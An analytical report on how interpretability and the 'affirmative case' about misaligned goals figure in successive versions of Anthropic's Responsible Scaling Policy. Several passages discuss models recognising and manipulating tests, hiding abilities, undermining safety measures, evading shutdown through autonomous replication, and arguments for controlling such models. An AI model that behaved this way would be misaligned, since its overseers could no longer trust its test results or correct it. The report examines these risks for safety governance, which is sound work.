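# Interpretability in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version by version

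## What the policy is and how its versions can be compared

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary public policy in which Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, sets out how it will handle catastrophic risks from the AI it builds. Anthropic issued the first version in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. It was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic (2023) wrote version 1.0 in the spirit of a framework that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group now known as METR, were then developing.

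In that first version, Anthropic guessed that the safety argument for its most capable future models would need to rest partly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, Anthropic called for an argument about misaligned goals, meaning aims a model pursues that its developers did not intend, but did not name interpretability as evidence. The 2026 version includes interpretability again, as a goal the company sets itself. Whether Anthropic dropped a promise or only a guess depends on the exact wording and on what each kind of evidence can establish.

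The policy covers only catastrophic risks. In 2023 "catastrophic" meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, that would not have happened without it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the term without figures and gives graver examples, namely existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with bias, privacy and ordinary misuse elsewhere.

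### Who can change it

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The 2023 rule was much the same. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five members with no financial stake in the company, who choose a share of the directors that was to grow into a majority. Anthropic has since announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, gave Trust-appointed directors most of the seats.

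The Trust is consulted on changes but cannot veto them, so it influences the wording indirectly, through the directors it picks. Nobody outside the company has to agree to a change, but Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and logging the differences.

### If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place

The original policy is conditional. If a model can do something dangerous, Anthropic must have certain safeguards in place before it trains the model further or releases it. People who disagree about when or whether such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does.

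Anthropic sorted these conditions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Its example for ASL-2 is a system that can give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. ASL-3 requires security good enough that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also requires red-teaming before release, in which experts try hard to get dangerous help from the model and must fail.

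Version 1.0 has a fairly exact procedure for checking whether a model is approaching the next level. Anthropic would test a model every three months and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It would design the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute before the model became dangerous. Because the buffer is larger than the fourfold testing interval, a model that fell just short of triggering one test should trigger the next before becoming dangerous. If a model triggered a test and the next level's security was ready, training could continue. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause training and investigate further. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic would need to replace it. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic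 had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence.

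The policy's terms have also changed. In 2023, "ASL-3" could mean the safeguards or, loosely, a model that needs them. From version 2.0 it means only the safeguards, and "Capability Threshold" refers to the abilities that call for them. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used ASLs only for protections it already maintains. For future models, it describes the kind of argument a developer should make, and it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to alone.

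### The versions

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, with ASL-2 and ASL-3 defined and ASL-4 only sketched |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI research ability; a new one for weapons development |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower scope for ASL-3 security against insiders |
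| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Trust to request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Further revision of the automated-research threshold; new rules on redaction |

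In 2023 Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, but by its own description version 3.0 was not. Anthropic posts redlines, which are copies with the changes marked, for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.3, but it lists none for 2.0 or 3.0, where the text changed most. The changelog is a partial substitute. Its entry for version 2.0 explains the "most notable changes" under eleven headings, none of which mentions interpretability, so finding out what happened to interpretability in that version requires comparing its text with the earlier one.

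### Looking inside a model

A language model is a very large set of weights that training adjusts until the outputs score well, and nobody writes the rules for its answers. A developer can read every weight and still not know why the model produced a given sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

One common method starts from the long list of numbers, *x*, that a layer of the model produces as it processes text. A single entry in the list seldom corresponds to a single idea. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum:

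*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is the strength of that direction in the text. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any one passage. The few directions that remain, which researchers call features, often correspond to something recognisable. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects what the model does. Other work traces how features affect one another as the model produces an answer. The sum is still an approximation, and a feature's label is a researcher's interpretation of the examples that activate it.

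Interpretability might matter to a safety policy because behavioural evidence, meaning what a model says and does in tests or in use, has a weakness. A model that can recognise a test may behave well in it whatever its goals are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer puts the chance that a new model has dangerous goals at 10 per cent, and runs a test that a model without such goals passes 99 per cent of the time. If a model with dangerous goals would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2 per cent. If the dangerous model recognises the test and also passes 99 per cent of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 10 per cent. More tests that both kinds of model pass equally often would not help, whatever the exact figures.

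Anthropic recognised a version of this problem from the beginning, warning in 2023 that a misaligned model at ASL-4 might be aware enough to hide its abilities under some testing regimes. By version 3.4, it would not guarantee that it could keep making its case about misaligned models, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its argument that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends on the ability to look inside it, along with careful training and a willingness to hold it back.

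Even with access to a model's internals, a researcher who searches its features for signs of deception and finds none has not ruled deception out, because the method may have missed the part of the computation that mattered. Interpretability helps most when researchers can use it to explain what the model is doing and why.

### Finding no danger and showing safety

The value of finding no danger depends on how likely the search was to find danger if there was any. An affirmative case, by contrast, gives positive grounds for believing that something is safe. Anthropic already had both ideas in 2023, when it wrote that higher safety levels might require affirmative evidence of a model's safety, which it thought generally impossible to provide at the time, or red-teaming that demonstrably fails to bring out catastrophic risks.

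For ASL-3, the policy relied on experts spending at least many dozens of hours on each topic without getting dangerous help from the model. This is a sensible standard for misuse, because the experts' failure gives some indication of how real attackers would fare. It works much less well when the concern is the model's own goals, because the model then partly determines what the experts find.

Other industries use the term "safety case" for a full, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore installations to submit a safety case to a regulator and have it accepted. The burden of proof is on the operator to show that the platform is safe.

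A safety case has a main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The August 2026 Risk Report has this structure. One of its claims is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without Anthropic noticing is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these particular models received, and an alignment assessment (Anthropic's examination of a model for misaligned behaviour or goals). Each supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". That claim is therefore stronger than any of the four supporting it, and combining them justifies the extra confidence only to the extent that they would not all fail for the same reason.

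In the changelog, Anthropic describes the evaluation process in version 2.0 as inspired by safety case methods, though it did not adopt the role that a regulator plays in them.

From version 2.0, the policy uses "affirmative case" in two senses. The first is an argument that a model's abilities are still well short of a Capability Threshold. The second is required after a model has crossed a threshold for AI research. According to Anthropic's February 2026 summary of this requirement, the company must identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it has mitigated them. Interpretability is mainly relevant to the second.

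### Six questions to ask of each version

A revision can tighten a requirement in one respect and loosen it in another. A firm "we will" doesn't constrain anyone yet if it applies only at a threshold that no model has reached. This report therefore uses six questions to compare the versions in each respect separately.

1. **How binding is the wording?** Anthropic variously commits, says it will, expects and guesses. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) it called the whole policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it called the policy a voluntary framework for mitigating risk.
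2. **What triggers the requirement?** It may be a test score or a judgement about what a model can do. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since version 3.0 and admits that it is hard to put into practice.
3. **What must Anthropic show?** Showing that a search found nothing is easier than showing that risk is low, and showing that risk is low compared with other companies' models is a different task again.
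4. **What kinds of evidence does the text name?** Anthropic may use interpretability under a clause that does not mention it, but it cannot breach that clause by leaving interpretability out.
5. **When must Anthropic specify the requirement, and when must it meet it?** In 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model. That is a deadline for writing the rule, well ahead of any deadline for satisfying it.
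6. **Who judges whether the case is good enough?**

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board and the Trust are informed afterwards. Both bodies must approve a Risk Report only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk other developers' models already pose. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, considered these substantive safeguards, but asked how the company would settle a disagreement between management, board and Trust, and whether the arrangement would hold when a delay cost money. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected more bluntly that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Outside review only partly answers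 this objection. Version 3.4 requires it when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public copy has significant redactions, or when the Trust asks for it. The reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning and can publish their disagreement, but they cannot stop a release.

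## September 2023: version 1.0 and its guess about ASL-4

In version 1.0, Anthropic specified safeguards for its existing models and for the next level of danger, ASL-3. It left the higher levels for later, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". It thought rules written in 2023 for much stronger systems would almost certainly not last. The biosafety levels it was copying list pathogens that already exist, but nobody had yet built an ASL-4 model.

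Version 1.0 covers ASL-4 in less than two pages, under the heading "Early Thoughts on ASL-4 and Higher". Anthropic called this section a guess, made so it could start preparing early, and warned that its ideas about higher levels were "likely to bear little resemblance to the final version".

### Three abilities that might define ASL-4

Anthropic guessed that a model would belong at ASL-4 if it met one or more of three criteria. One was critical misuse, where AI would have become the main source of national security risk in a major field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, rather than just adding substantially to the risk of catastrophe, as at ASL-3. Security professionals discussing that field would mostly talk about attacks involving AI. A related criterion was that releasing the system without safeguards could cause millions of deaths.

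Another was autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown in the real world indefinitely, although people making a focused effort could still stop the model. Anthropic had no test for this ability at ASL-4, but it had a draft test for the weaker ASL-3 version. The draft had five sample tasks, such as writing a worm that spreads across poorly secured machines, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the ASL-3 threshold if it passed half the tasks.

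Anthropic framed the last criterion, autonomous AI research, as a problem of theft. A model would qualify if its weights would be a massive boost to a malicious AI development programme, for example by making that programme much more likely to build systems that met the other criteria. In later versions Anthropic links AI research ability to the danger that a model pursues goals of its own, but the 2023 criterion does not include that concern.

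### The "affirmative case"

The sketch of safeguards for ASL-4 has five items. Security would have to make stealing the model prohibitively costly for a state, even with help from many employees and from the model itself. Automated systems would check all use, inside and outside the company, for attempts to cause harm, copy the weights out or change training runs, and an alarm would trigger a shutdown. Tests would have to account for a model capable of systematically undermining them. External audits would help verify the other measures.

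Interpretability appears in the remaining item, "Safety research". Anthropic wanted enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and model evaluations to make an "affirmative case" that its models will not autonomously attempt to strategically undermine Anthropic's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. The phrase "affirmative case" dates from September 2023, a year before version 2.0.

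Interpretability was one of three named sciences, which Anthropic did not rank or weight. This arguably left room for a case in which strong results from training and evaluations made up for weak ones from interpretability. But alignment training is meant to give a model the aims its developers want, and evaluations mostly measure what the model then does. Of the three, only interpretability offers evidence beyond behaviour, which matters if a model can undermine its tests.

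The case also had to address what a model would try to do, which is harder to establish than what it can do. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, explained the difference in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). A capabilities evaluation tests whether a model could do something, such as replicate itself, if it tried. Hubinger thought researchers could test this reliably with careful engineering and some extra training to bring the ability out. A safety evaluation tests when a model would try. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to test this robustly, and that doing so would probably require evaluations based on understanding the model.

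The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar distinction in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. A developer can argue either that a model is unlikely to try anything seriously dangerous or that it couldn't succeed without getting caught first. Greenblatt called the second argument "control". He put the chance of good control arguments for early transformative AI at about 70 per cent, and thought they would cut risk by a factor of three to five. He thought the technology of the time was very far from letting anyone judge a powerful model's inclinations with confidence.

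Anthropic had asked for an argument that the model won't try to undermine the safeguards. This is harder than showing that Anthropic would catch a model in time, which might help to rule out a catastrophe but would not show that the model won't try.

### Three wordings in six weeks

Anthropic described the role of interpretability differently in the announcement it published with the policy. It wrote that ASL-4 measures "may require methods of assurance that are unsolved research problems today", and gave the example of using interpretability to demonstrate mechanistically that a model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours.

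Amodei went further on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he said that Anthropic would probably have to understand in precise detail how an ASL-4 model works before it could make an "affirmative case" that the model is safe.

| | Policy | Announcement | Amodei at Bletchley |
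|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the wording | "A possible sketch" | "May require" | "Likely" |
| Role of interpretability | One of three sciences that must make enough progress | An example of a method that ASL-4 might need | The means of making the case |
| Conclusion to establish | Models will not attempt to undermine safety measures or cause catastrophe | A model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours | The model is safe |

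The announcement is stronger than the policy in one respect, because the word "mechanistically" rules out a record of good behaviour, however long, as the demonstration. It is weaker in other respects, because interpretability is only an example, "unlikely" is a lower bar than "will not", and "certain" behaviours could be a short list. For instance, Anthropic could have shown that a model was unlikely to copy its own weights to an outside server without showing much about its goals in general.

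Amodei's version gives interpretability the largest role, because there would be no case without an understanding of the model's internals, but it was a prediction in a speech. He also said that several teams, including interpretability, had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 measures in time. This is some evidence that Anthropic was investing in interpretability, although none of the ASL-3 measures in version 1.0 depended on it.

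Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to a request from the British government, repeats much of the announcement almost word for word but omits the sentence on interpretability, along with the rest of the paragraph about safeguards at each level. Because the whole paragraph is missing, Anthropic was probably shortening the text rather than changing its mind.

### What Anthropic promised to write before ASL-3

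Anthropic promised to replace the guess with a proper definition, but it did not describe the promise consistently. In the policy's opening framework, it committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In the detailed commitments, it promised more specifically to define ASL-4 *capabilities* and develop a protocol for testing for their warning signs before continuing to train any model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. It did not mention safeguards there. In the announcement, however, Anthropic said that it had not yet written its ASL-4 *measures* and had committed to writing them before it reached ASL-3.

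Interpretability was in the list of safeguards, so whether Anthropic had to specify its role depends on which version of the promise counts. If Anthropic had promised only to define capabilities and tests, it could keep its word without ever saying what an affirmative case should contain. A promise to write the safeguards too would have required it to decide before ASL-3 what part interpretability would play, or openly drop it.

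The policy gives some support to both readings. Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-N" refers primarily to a set of safety measures, so defining ASL-4 would naturally include defining its safeguards. But wherever Anthropic spelled out the commitment as a task with a deadline, including in its summary table, it listed only capabilities and evaluations.

The narrower reading fits the detailed commitments better. Someone who read only the announcement would reasonably have expected the broader one. Amodei's audience at Bletchley might have too, since they heard that Anthropic had to define ASL-4 "rigorously" by the time it reached ASL-3. The ambiguity mattered in 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards and Hubinger answered a critic by citing two capability thresholds as the specification of ASL-4.

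Under either reading, Anthropic had set no minimum standard for the definition, so a few general paragraphs would have met the deadline just as a detailed protocol would.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause. In its answer to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. In the announcement, it used milder language, writing that the ASL system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause.

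Amodei distinguished this conditional promise from the general halt to AI development that some campaigners wanted. In a podcast interview on 6 October 2023, which a reader quoted in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, he called stopping indefinitely or for a set period an extreme position that did not make much sense to him.

Anthropic might loosen the restrictions substantially only if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. The exception did not cover ordinary competition. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, because the risk from those models did not make it acceptable for its own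 to pose a risk too.

People later disputed whether Anthropic had promised to pause alone. Another comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* quotes an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, said that such policies were never meant as a promise to pause "no matter what everyone else is doing". A further comment cites the 2023 footnote against him. The footnote is about how to measure risk, so it does not settle the question by itself. But Anthropic had also told the British government that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", and the pause commitment has no condition about competitors. The 2023 text is much easier to read as a promise to pause alone, though the board could amend that promise.

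Version 1.0 is less clear about whether the lack of an affirmative case would have triggered a pause. Anthropic divided safeguards into containment measures, which it needed before training a model further, and deployment measures, which it needed before anyone used the model, even inside the company. It didn't say which group the affirmative case belonged to. If the case was a deployment measure, Anthropic could have finished training an ASL-4 model before making the argument about the model's goals. But Anthropic counted a model escaping during internal use among the risks that containment should address, which suggests that at least part of the case was a containment measure.

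### The unpaid IOU

Several early readers described the ASL-4 section as an IOU. In their dialogue, Greenblatt said that Anthropic had written an IOU on "the most important questions" and that this was probably acceptable. He gave about a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 evaluations and some specific safeguards within two years, provided no model triggered ASL-3 first. Habryka roughly agreed with the figure but was more worried about the other 40 per cent. In that case, the policy would have won Anthropic the support of people concerned about AI risk, but Anthropic would never have produced the promised standards. He feared that by then so many safety researchers would depend on good relations with AI companies that few could object effectively. Greenblatt proposed keeping up the pressure and withholding full endorsement until Anthropic delivered.

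The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) also used the term in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), but thought Anthropic's guess was much better than none. He wanted Anthropic to define ASL-4 immediately, or at least to list signs that a model might have reached it. He approved of the rule that training near an undefined level must stop until Anthropic defined it. He was less comfortable with the rule that let Anthropic replace a test it decided had been too cautious, since a company under pressure could dismiss a real alarm that way. He accepted that this was a hard problem, because people will avoid setting off an alarm they can never switch off.

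A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* made a more modest request. The commenter thought the policy made no interesting claims yet, and wanted Anthropic to publish tentative ASL-4 evaluations along with the best safety argument that existing science allowed. Anthropic could then explain why that argument was not good enough. This seems to me the most useful of the early suggestions, because nobody needs to know the final standard in advance.

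One reason to wait, according to the same discussion, was that nobody knew how to measure a developer's understanding of a model, so a test written into a policy in 2023 would probably measure the wrong thing.

Vaniver, in *Vaniver’s thoughts on Anthropic’s RSP*, praised the promise to finance a pause but worried that Anthropic might handle the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3 well, lead everyone to trust the system, and then fail at the step to ASL-4. One commenter was optimistic about detecting dangerous abilities but more concerned about how a company would find reason to believe that a model with those abilities was still safe. The affirmative case was supposed to solve that problem.

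Anthropic had not defined an affirmative case, however, and a comment on Amodei's remarks described two versions of one. In the strong version, the developer understands the system and can give something close to a formal guarantee about its dangers. In the weak version, the developer reports that red-teamers failed to break the model with existing techniques. The commenter thought the weak version would be much worse, and that a lot would depend on how people interpreted and enforced the idea. Amodei spoke of precise understanding, which suggests the strong version, but the policy did not rule out the weak one.

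Hubinger described how the strong version might come about. While models were too weak to take over, safety would rest mainly on tests of their abilities. Governments would meanwhile turn company policies into law. Researchers would solve the problem of understanding-based evaluations by the time anyone had to specify what would show that a more dangerous model was safe. When critics objected that this assumed a solution to an unsolved problem, he replied that he was not predicting one, and that every story of success had to make such an assumption.

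That is a fair defence of hoping the research will succeed, but a policy also has to deal with the case in which it fails. On paper, Anthropic would then pause. Greenblatt thought that good affirmative cases based on mechanistic interpretability were quite unlikely within five years, and that requiring them would therefore be close to a ban. If he was right and models improved quickly, Anthropic would have to pause for years, accept another kind of evidence or change the policy.

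Supporters of these policies considered them insufficient. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR expected that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk, because it created urgency about protective measures and made a pause more likely if those measures were late. He did not consider it a substitute for regulation, and Amodei told the summit much the same.

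### The six questions

The interpretability item was barely binding. It was part of a possible sketch for ASL-4, a level that Anthropic had only guessed at. The firm commitments around it were to define ASL-4 and to pause.

Meeting any one of the three guessed criteria would have placed a model at ASL-4. A model that qualified only because it could help people make biological weapons would therefore still have needed an affirmative case about its own conduct. Anthropic had not yet written the tests that would show when a model had reached ASL-4.

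Anthropic set itself a demanding standard, since it wrote that models "will not" make such attempts and gave no acceptable probability of being wrong. It named interpretability as one kind of evidence, alongside alignment training and evaluations.

Anthropic had to write at least part of the ASL-4 standard before it trained a model past the ASL-3 tests. It left open whether the affirmative case was a condition for training or only for use, so the deadline for making that case was unclear.

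Version 1.0 did not assign anyone to judge the case. The Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board and the Trust each quarter on how Anthropic was carrying out the policy, including any deficiencies. For ASL-4, Anthropic thought external audits should support verification, because a company operating such models could do great harm to everyone else. Anthropic did not say who the auditors would be or what would happen if they found the case unconvincing.

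## October 2024: version 2.0 drops interpretability and keeps the affirmative case

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in May 2024 ahead of an AI summit in Seoul, gave the first real indication of how the company meant to do that.

### The plan in May 2024

Anthropic restated the policy as five commitments. It would identify "Red Line Capabilities", meaning abilities too dangerous for its existing safeguards, and test its models for them. It would build the ASL-3 standard for models that had them, and publish the standard's upper limit before doing anything that needed the standard. It would also set up checks that it was following these commitments.

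The upper limit was to be a second set of red lines, which would require ASL-4, along with a process to test for them. The 2023 texts did not make clear whether Anthropic would define the ASL-4 safeguards or only the abilities that required them. In May 2024 it committed to defining only the abilities.

Anthropic also explained that it was reluctant to describe safeguards early because, in such a fast-moving field, it found it hard to define them, or even the methods for judging them, in advance. For ASL-3 and later standards, it expected to give a high-level sketch and "attestation" standards that the safeguards must meet before use. For security, it could state the goal of stopping attackers without state backing and leave the detailed controls for later. Before relying on those controls, it would need a full list of them, a review by disinterested experts and the board's approval.

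A standard written this way would state a goal and a way to check whether Anthropic had met it, so there would be no need to name interpretability. The post describes the work of several safety teams in some detail but does not mention interpretability.

Anthropic also saw a drawback to flexibility. Five months before it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, it wrote that deciding in advance which test results would be worrying helps prevent commercial pressure from relaxing standards, even if the resulting thresholds are somewhat crude.

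### When to upgrade, and to what

In version 2.0, a Capability Threshold determines when Anthropic must strengthen its protections, and the Required Safeguards set the standard those protections must meet. Separating the two lets Anthropic match safeguards to particular abilities. A model might need better protection against theft, for example, without needing new limits on how customers use it.

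Anthropic set two thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for AI research and development (AI R&D). A model crosses the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. Anthropic defined that help relative to what the same people could do with funding, up to a year and the online resources of 2023. A model that crosses this threshold requires ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks but listed them among the abilities it would keep investigating.

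The safeguards also come in two kinds, Deployment Standards against people misusing a model and Security Standards against people stealing it. Neither is designed for a model that pursues its own aims. Anthropic acknowledged this briefly, saying it expected to refine the framework for future risks such as an AI system that tries to subvert its operators' goals.

The testing procedure puts more of the burden of proof on Anthropic. Anthropic must run a full assessment when a model's effective compute has grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made since training. As part of the assessment, it must identify the most likely routes to harm, test for the abilities they depend on, try hard to bring those abilities out, and forecast how soon they might appear. If Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed that threshold.

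The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, had said in a scorecard that version 1.0 did not put the burden of proof on the developer, and a reader commenting on *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* had agreed. Version 2.0 does put it there for dangerous abilities, although Anthropic still decides whether it has met the burden.

### What disappeared

The word "interpretability" does not appear in the main text, appendices or changelog of version 2.0. Anthropic removed the entire ASL-4 sketch, not just the "Safety research" item that had named interpretability, and the changelog doesn't mention the removal. In the closest entry, Anthropic says it made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", but that entry refers to ASL-3.

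One remaining requirement could give interpretability a role. When Anthropic tests a model for a dangerous ability, it must explain why the tests gave the results they did. Looking inside the model might help show whether a poor score means that the model lacks the ability or that it held back. But Anthropic paired this requirement with a check that the results reflect the model's abilities and not a flaw in the test, and reading transcripts carefully would often be enough for that. The requirement also concerns what a model can do, while the 2023 item concerned what it would try to do.

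### Three kinds of affirmative case

Anthropic uses "affirmative case" for three different arguments in version 2.0.

| Where it appears | What Anthropic must argue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Capability Report | A model is far enough below a threshold | Required after a full assessment, to stay at ASL-2 |
| Safeguards Report | Anthropic has met the ASL-3 standard | Required before it relies on that standard |
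| AI R&D threshold | Something about the risk of misaligned goals | Expected to become a requirement |

The argument in a Capability Report is usually the easiest to make, because a model that cannot do something dangerous is safe in that respect whatever its goals are. But the argument stops working once models become capable enough. A Safeguards Report argues that outsiders would probably fail to steal the model, or that they would fail to get dangerous help from it.

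Only the case about misaligned goals comes from the 2023 sketch. Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security for a model past the AI R&D threshold, and expected that "a strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals would also be required. This case should be "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation".

This is a prediction about a future requirement. It is firmer than a guess in a "possible sketch", because Anthropic put it in the main table of thresholds and safeguards, but weaker than the security requirement beside it, which "is required".

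Version 2.0 is also much vaguer about what the case must conclude. In 2023 the case had to show what models "will not" attempt, while in 2024 it had to be "about the risk". Anthropic could meet that description by arguing that the risk is negligible, or that it is considerable but worth taking. Requiring a "strong" case rules out a careless argument but doesn't specify what the argument must establish.

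In a footnote, Anthropic promised to specify these requirements more precisely when its models reached a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This improved on version 1.0 in one respect, because Anthropic had now tied a promise to describe the case to an event it could test for.

### The paper linked beside the clause

The page with this clause links to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. Anthropic had used the phrase "affirmative case" in September 2023, a month before the paper first appeared, so the phrase did not come from the paper, which uses the term "safety cases".

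The underlying idea is very similar, though. Bengio and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof, because current tests can easily miss problems. Developers would have to make safety cases with falsifiable claims, showing that the system will not cross certain red lines.

Two other works develop the same idea. *Affirmative safety* (2024), whose title is closer to Anthropic's phrase, proposes regulating advanced AI with the burden of proof used in other high-risk industries. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, require a case to show that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. This is more definite than a case "about the risk" because it states the conclusion and the setting in which it has to hold.

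Anthropic left out two parts of what Bengio and colleagues propose. Under their proposal, governments set the acceptable level of risk and employ experts and outside auditors to assess the developer's argument. Bengio and colleagues also warn that purely behavioural tests may fail for advanced systems, and they list interpretability among the areas that need breakthroughs. The paper Anthropic linked to therefore explains why a case about misaligned goals might need evidence from inside the model, but Anthropic's own clause doesn't name any evidence.

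### The threshold that would trigger the case

A model reaches the AI R&D threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, judged by its performance on representative tasks. It also reaches the threshold if it can cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which AI improves.

Anthropic defined the acceleration in terms of effective compute. It estimated that three things had improved the leading models each year between 2018 and early 2024. The computing power used for training grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms were worth a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training, such as better prompting and tools, a further factor of 3. These gains multiply:

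4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Effective compute therefore grew about 35-fold in a typical year. Over two typical years, it grew 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A model would cross the threshold if Anthropic saw, or projected, about a 1,000-fold increase in a single year for the world's most capable model.

The result is sensitive to its inputs, including the factor of 3, which Anthropic called an informal estimate. If the true factor were 2, the increase would be about 24-fold in a typical year and only about 550-fold over two years.

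Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, raised this and other problems in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so a company has to infer it from noisy test scores. And if Anthropic waited until it had observed a year of 1,000-fold growth in effective compute, progress would be even faster by then. Allowing for projections partly addresses this delay, but it means relying on a forecast.

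He also pointed out that AI researchers' contribution would have to more than double for the overall rate of progress to double. If computing power kept growing 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms and post-training methods would have to supply the rest of the 1,225-fold increase, or about 290-fold, instead of their usual 8.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits this kind of growth, that is about 2.7 times as fast. An AI system could therefore speed up research considerably without Anthropic reaching this part of the threshold. Such a system might meet the entry-level researcher test first, but Anthropic had not said which tasks that test would use.

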